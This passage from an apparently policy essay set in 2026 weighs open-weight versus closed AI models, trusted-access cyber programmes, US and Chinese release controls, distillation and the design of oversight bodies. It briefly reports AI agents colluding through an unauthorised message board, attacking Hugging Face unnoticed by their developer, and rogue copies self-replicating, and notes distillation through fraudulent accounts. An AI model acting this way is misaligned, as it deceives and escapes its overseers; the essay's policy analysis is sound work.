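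A defending agent might also take the attacker's side. *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, a post on LessWrong, objects that Buterin's defensive technologies would come from AI systems. If the best systems were allied with the attacker, they could fail to produce a crucial defence or produce a bad one. Buterin partly anticipates this by requiring that the AI leading the attack not control everyone's local security. Decentralists want many independent developers for the same reason. A downloaded model at least lets a defender run a copy that no outside company can secretly change.

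However, agents with independent owners won't necessarily act independently. OpenAI's agents cooperated through their unauthorised message board, and agents working for different owners might do the same if they could communicate. Defenders could keep their agents off shared channels and have ordinary software check their work, but this would also make it harder for good agents to cooperate.

### Lending defenders closed models

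Developers can also give defenders strong models without publishing the weights. In April 2026 OpenAI expanded a programme for thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). Those who passed the strictest checks could apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less security work and to analyse programs without their source code. Approved security companies can build OpenAI's models into products for their customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026), so a small business could benefit without applying. Anthropic also has a programme, with three levels of access.

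If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by several months, defenders with trusted access to the closed models have that long to find and repair flaws before anyone can download a model that finds them just as easily. The backlog of unrepaired flaws suggests that several months may not be enough, but publishing the best models' weights immediately would give defenders no head start.

Decentralists object that whoever provides access to a model can withdraw it. In June 2026, a US government export order led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Security executives asked the government to lift the order, according to ABC News's *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers approved by the administration, according to O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models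 to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Congresswoman Lori Trahan complained that officials were choosing the customers company by company, with no law, process or oversight.

Foreign defenders have the most reason to worry, because the export order excluded them. A provider may also refuse customers it can't monitor. OpenAI warns that it may limit access to its more permissive models for organisations that don't let it keep records of their requests. These could include the organisations with the most sensitive data.

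A written process with notice and a right of appeal would make decisions to withdraw a defender's access to closed models less arbitrary. Defenders could also keep an existing open-weight model as a backup, which requires no new releases. But the backup will become less useful as attackers get better models, and a defender who loses access to closed models will then need a newer open-weight model.

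## Could central oversight keep capable models from being released?

Good defences might limit the harm rogue copies do, but nobody can recall the copies. An authority that wants to keep a dangerous model out of circulation therefore has to act before the developer publishes the weights. The American and Chinese governments both considered restricting open-weight models in 2026. By early December, neither appeared to have stopped a developer from publishing one.

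### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. According to Caixin Global (2026), it ranked third on Artificial Analysis, behind the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and first on a coding leaderboard. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described alarm in Washington that China was erasing America's lead.

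American officials had eleven days between the announcement and the release. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, which means training its own model on Fable's answers. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of sanctions if the government confirmed a theft of intellectual property. China's Ministry of Commerce flatly denied the accusation in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* and argued that distillation is common in both countries.

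The Commerce Department had considered putting Chinese AI developers on its Entity List, which would stop Americans from using their technology without a licence, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). Officials also considered limits on government purchasing and security warnings. All of these measures would have discouraged Americans from using K3, but none would have prevented Moonshot from publishing it. The government could perhaps have pressed Hugging Face, an American company, to refuse to host it, but Moonshot could then have used a Chinese website.

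In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) argue that the US government has no legal tool for controlling published weights. A rule issued in January 2025 would have required export licences for the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights. The government rescinded the rule two days before it was due to take effect.

### The open letter and Anthropic's reply

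On 24 July, 25 organisations published an open letter against restricting open-weight models. Caixin Global credits Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, with leading it, while Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) credits Microsoft. The original list of signatories in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* does not include OpenAI, Google or Amazon. Google and OpenAI signed that weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open models. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories.

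Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) accepts that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, but argues that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without OpenAI noticing shortly before the letter, which supports this argument. The signatories also expect many independent teams to find and fix flaws in open models, but the letter offers no remedy for copies that are already misbehaving.

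Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a company statement on 27 July that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". His main worry is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States has, and he thinks this risk is the same whether or not the weights are public. He also worries about misuse and about models with serious alignment problems, and thinks open weights may add to these risks because developers can't easily monitor such models or maintain their safeguards, and "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn".

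Even so, Amodei thinks banning American businesses from using these models would do nothing to prevent misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". For the same reason, a ban would not stop rogue agents. He instead calls for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

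The testing proposal could amount to a ban on some open models. Amodei does not specify what should happen to a model that fails. Unless its developer were barred from publishing it, the test would prevent nothing, but such a bar would let whoever ran the tests decide which weights the public could have. The same test could also be harder for open models to pass, because a closed developer might satisfy the testers by promising to monitor its customers, which an open-weight developer can't do. Amodei adds that testing would have to be global to work, which means China would have to take part.

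### China's mixed signals

The day after Moonshot announced K3, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". He also asked for "security and controllability" and better measures against loss of control. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that Beijing supports open models but has not decided how to balance them against security.

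Open release helps China cope with its limited computing power. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors in May that China had only 5% as much as the United States. Publishing weights lets developers elsewhere improve Chinese models and run them on their own machines. It also lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to those models, and it spreads Chinese technology in poorer countries.

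An engineer at Z.AI told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights adds little danger, because few people have enough computing power to use the largest models in a way that threatens China, and the United States already has better ones. This may be a fair assessment of the threat from other states, but it is less convincing for rogue agents, since a single rented server can run one.

Several Chinese scholars want tiered controls on AI models. At a meeting convened by China's Supreme People's Court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed that developers file basic models with the government, submit the most advanced ones to security reviews and export controls, and in principle not publish technology central to national security. Huang Li would ban the publication of any model whose weights could help someone make biological weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Read literally,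 this ban would cover most of the leading open models, which are already good at finding software flaws.

China's government moved partway towards tiers in October. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), a draft from the Ministry of Commerce, would add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. It would ban exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws with AI. The ministry told Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, that one aim was to keep AI under human control. But it promised automatic licences for publishing AI technology as open source, and exempted technology that is already public.

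These controls would therefore leave most open releases alone, at least for now, but they would give the government a licensing system that it could later tighten. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) similarly argues that Beijing is letting models out while making clear that it can stop them. A week after the draft came out, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had won approval for global use of their models, according to AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026). Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro in early November.

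That month Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?", an essay warning that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. This may mean some senior officials take loss of control seriously, but the essay is not binding.

### What governments had decided by December 2026

| Government | Measure | Status | Likely effect on open release |
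|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Putting Chinese AI developers on the Entity List | Considered but not done | None directly |
| United States | Making companies disclose their use of Chinese models | Under discussion in November | None directly |
| United States | Making overseas data centres identify users from China and some other countries | In force since 16 November | Might slow the training of new models |
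| China | Registering exports of the listed technologies | In force since 16 October | Gives the government advance notice of some transfers |
| China | Export bans and licences for the listed technologies | Draft, with comments closed on 15 November | Small, if licences for open release stay automatic |

The disclosure plan would make companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Officials hoped this would discourage companies from using the models without angering industry or Beijing. The plan may come too late to have much effect, since the three most used models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, were Chinese.

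In September the two governments set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Officials in RAND's exercises had wanted something like this. The channel could help both countries respond to a rogue agent, but it doesn't commit either to preventing a release.

### How capability leaks past a national rule

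A US-only ban on open release would have little effect on the best open models, because they are Chinese. A Chinese ban would do more, but it would leave available American open models such as Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam, along with everything Chinese developers have already published. Some developers may close their models without a ban. Alibaba sold the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only as a service. With Qwen 3.8 it went back to publishing its largest models, while seeking a share of other hosts' revenue.

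Theft could put a closed model into circulation without its developer's consent. It could also do more damage than any other kind of leak, because the thief would get the best model available instead of one several months behind. In July, Chinese officials discussed treating theft or leakage of AI technology as a national security offence. Harsher punishment might deter an employee but would hardly deter a foreign intelligence agency.

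A developer doesn't need a model's weights to distil it. Anthropic told the US Senate that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had exchanged 28.8 million messages with Claude through about 25,000 fraudulent accounts in 44 days. That is about 26 exchanges a day for each account, no more than a busy programmer might make, so Anthropic could not have caught them by looking only for heavy users. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic introduced new defences in October, including one that stops users from altering the record of a conversation to extract the model's reasoning. A developer could prevent outsiders from distilling its model by not selling it, but it would lose the revenue.

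Developers can get around chip controls too. Tang (2026) explains in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that Chinese companies have rented American chips in other countries' data centres, and that the Commerce Department's November rule is meant to stop this. Training a model by distillation also requires fewer chips.

Better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less computation each year, so a limit on training gradually stops working even if everyone obeys it. Suppose a dangerous model takes C operations to train today, the law forbids runs above L operations, and the computation needed falls by a factor of g each year. The dangerous model becomes legal to train after t years:

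t = ln(C/L) / ln(g)

If training a capable model takes 10^26 operations and better algorithms cut that number by a factor of three each year, it would take about 4.2 years to fall to 10^24, the limit in Barnett and Scher's draft treaty. It would take 6.6 years if the factor were two, and two years if it were ten. Restricting research would lengthen this period, but it would be much harder to enforce than the limit, because people can work on algorithms without a large data centre.

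### How far open models trail closed ones

The best working estimate is that open models trail the leading closed ones by about six months. Webster calls this the consensus in Silicon Valley for the leading Chinese open models. Amodei writes that distillation can bring China to within "a few months" of the United States. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) cites independent measures that put K3 within one generation of the best American models. Liang puts the gap at two years, but he was describing the effect of China's shortage of computing power, not comparing the scores of released models.

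The lag also depends on the ability. An analysis by the American and British governments rated the leading Chinese models well behind the best American ones at offensive hacking, though K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting such attacks. K3.1 Pro has since become much better at exploiting software flaws, so that gap has probably narrowed. Developers also keep their newest models private for a while, as OpenAI did with the prototype that attacked Hugging Face, so open models lag further behind the best unreleased models than behind the best released ones.

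### What a delay is worth

A rule that can't prevent a dangerous release may still postpone it. Suppose six developers could each publish a model with some dangerous ability, at random times averaging once a year. If a rule stops some of them, the average wait for the first release depends on how many remain free to publish:

| Developers the rule stops | Average wait for the first release |
|---|---|
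| None | 2 months |
| Two | 3 months |
| Four | 6 months |
| Five | 12 months |
| All six | No release |

Stopping the first two developers delays release by only a month, but stopping the fifth adds six months. A rule therefore achieves little when it covers only a few developers, and much more once it covers nearly all of them. This gives the United States and China a reason to act together, since each gains little by acting alone. Real developers would differ in speed and watch one another, and theft could shorten the delay at any point.

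How much a delay helps depends on how people use it. If defenders repaired half of the remaining weaknesses every six months, a six-month delay would leave half of them when the open model arrived, and a two-year delay would leave about 6%. Software defenders might manage roughly this rate if they cleared their backlog. Delay helps less against biological weapons, for which Amodei expects defences to take years even in the best case.

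Delay also gives governments time to learn from closed models. Chinese experts told Webster that Americans will probably be the first to encounter any unexpected dangers from AI, and Chinese officials may think this leaves time to block the next open releases. This works only if American companies notice the danger and disclose it. In July, OpenAI took almost two weeks to do so.

On 28 July, 1,324 employees of leading AI developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it. Such methods could also delay dangerous open models, though the signatories did not ask for a ban on open models.

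### How the power to block and stop models could go wrong

A body that could block releases and order shutdowns would have power over everyone who depends on AI. It could use safety as a pretext to punish a company, as some suspected the US government of doing when it acted against Anthropic in June. It could also favour companies it liked. A ban on open models would make more customers pay for closed ones, and Amodei admits that a ban on Chinese models would shield American companies from competition, though he denies that this is his aim. White House adviser David Sacks has accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business.

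A regulator could be captured without anyone being dishonest. The people who know most about testing advanced models often work for companies that sell them, or used to, and a regulator would depend on their advice. They might believe that only models with their own company's kind of safeguards are safe.

A government could also use a safety review to control what models say. China already has detailed rules on political censorship in AI services, and its developers build some political discipline into the weights, as Webster notes. An agency that could block a model for helping users create a virus could also block one for how it describes a massacre. If the agency kept its reasons secret, outsiders might not know whether it had blocked a model for safety or political reasons.

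Officials can also use pressure that courts can't easily review, because a company that gives up a model for fear of future trouble has no order to appeal. Dean Ball, who now works for OpenAI, predicted in July that the Trump administration would discourage the use of Chinese models by creating legal uncertainty instead of banning them, according to The Decoder. Making companies publicly disclose their use of those models would be a similar tactic.

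Using the power may also increase demand for models it doesn't cover. Cheung and Wang report that Chinese scholars value downloaded weights because a government, bank or army that relies on someone else's closed model can lose access at any time. The June order against Anthropic showed foreign customers that this could happen overnight. Every shutdown that looks arbitrary gives other countries another reason to want open weights, which makes an international agreement to restrict them harder to reach.

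### Courts, narrow triggers and several keyholders

Courts are better suited to reviewing a blocked release than an emergency shutdown. If a judge takes a month to decide whether a developer may publish, the benefits are delayed by a month, whereas a rogue agent could make many copies of itself in that time. A law could let the government hold up a release for, say, 60 days, after which the developer could publish unless a court agreed that the model was dangerous. This would put the burden of proof on the government. However, much of the evidence would come from secret tests, which judges may be reluctant to question. In China, a developer would be much less likely to defeat the government in court.

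Narrow legal triggers limit the grounds on which a government can block a release or order a shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act in Congress attempts this for shutdowns, but a trigger that requires deaths or large losses would come too late to prevent a release. A law on releases would have to rely on what a model can do in tests, such as copying itself to defended machines, and developers would argue about whether the tests were realistic.

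Requiring several people to approve an order makes capture harder, as shared keys do for chips. If each member of a five-member board had an independent 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance of a corrupt majority would be under 1%. If one president appointed all five for their loyalty, their judgements would not be independent and the extra members would add little protection. A board drawn from rival parties or states would be harder to capture, but it might not agree in time to block a dangerous model.

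### Whether limiting oversight to the most dangerous models is enough

Amodei would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities, from compulsory testing, so the authority would block fewer harmless models. Suppose developers want to publish 100 models a year, two of them dangerous, and a test catches 90% of dangerous models but wrongly fails 5% of safe ones. If the authority tested all 100, it would block 6.7 on average, 73% of them safe. If it tested only the ten most capable, and both dangerous models were among them, it would block 2.2 on average, 18% of them safe.

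Under limited oversight, people could also keep using the open models they already had, which no authority could withdraw, and publish new ones below the threshold. A hospital or newspaper that ran one of these models would not depend on the authority's goodwill. This answers much of the worry that a central authority could abuse its power over everyone who depends on AI, but if the most capable models become far more useful than the rest, whoever controls access to them will still hold great power.

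The limit may not last, either. If the authority always tested only the ten most capable models, it would eventually miss cheaper ones as dangerous as this year's best. If it instead tested every model above a fixed level of danger, more models would qualify each year as training became cheaper, and the authority's reach would grow without any change in the law. It might start with ten models and have hundreds to review a few years later, unless people had used the delay to build defences that made those models less dangerous.
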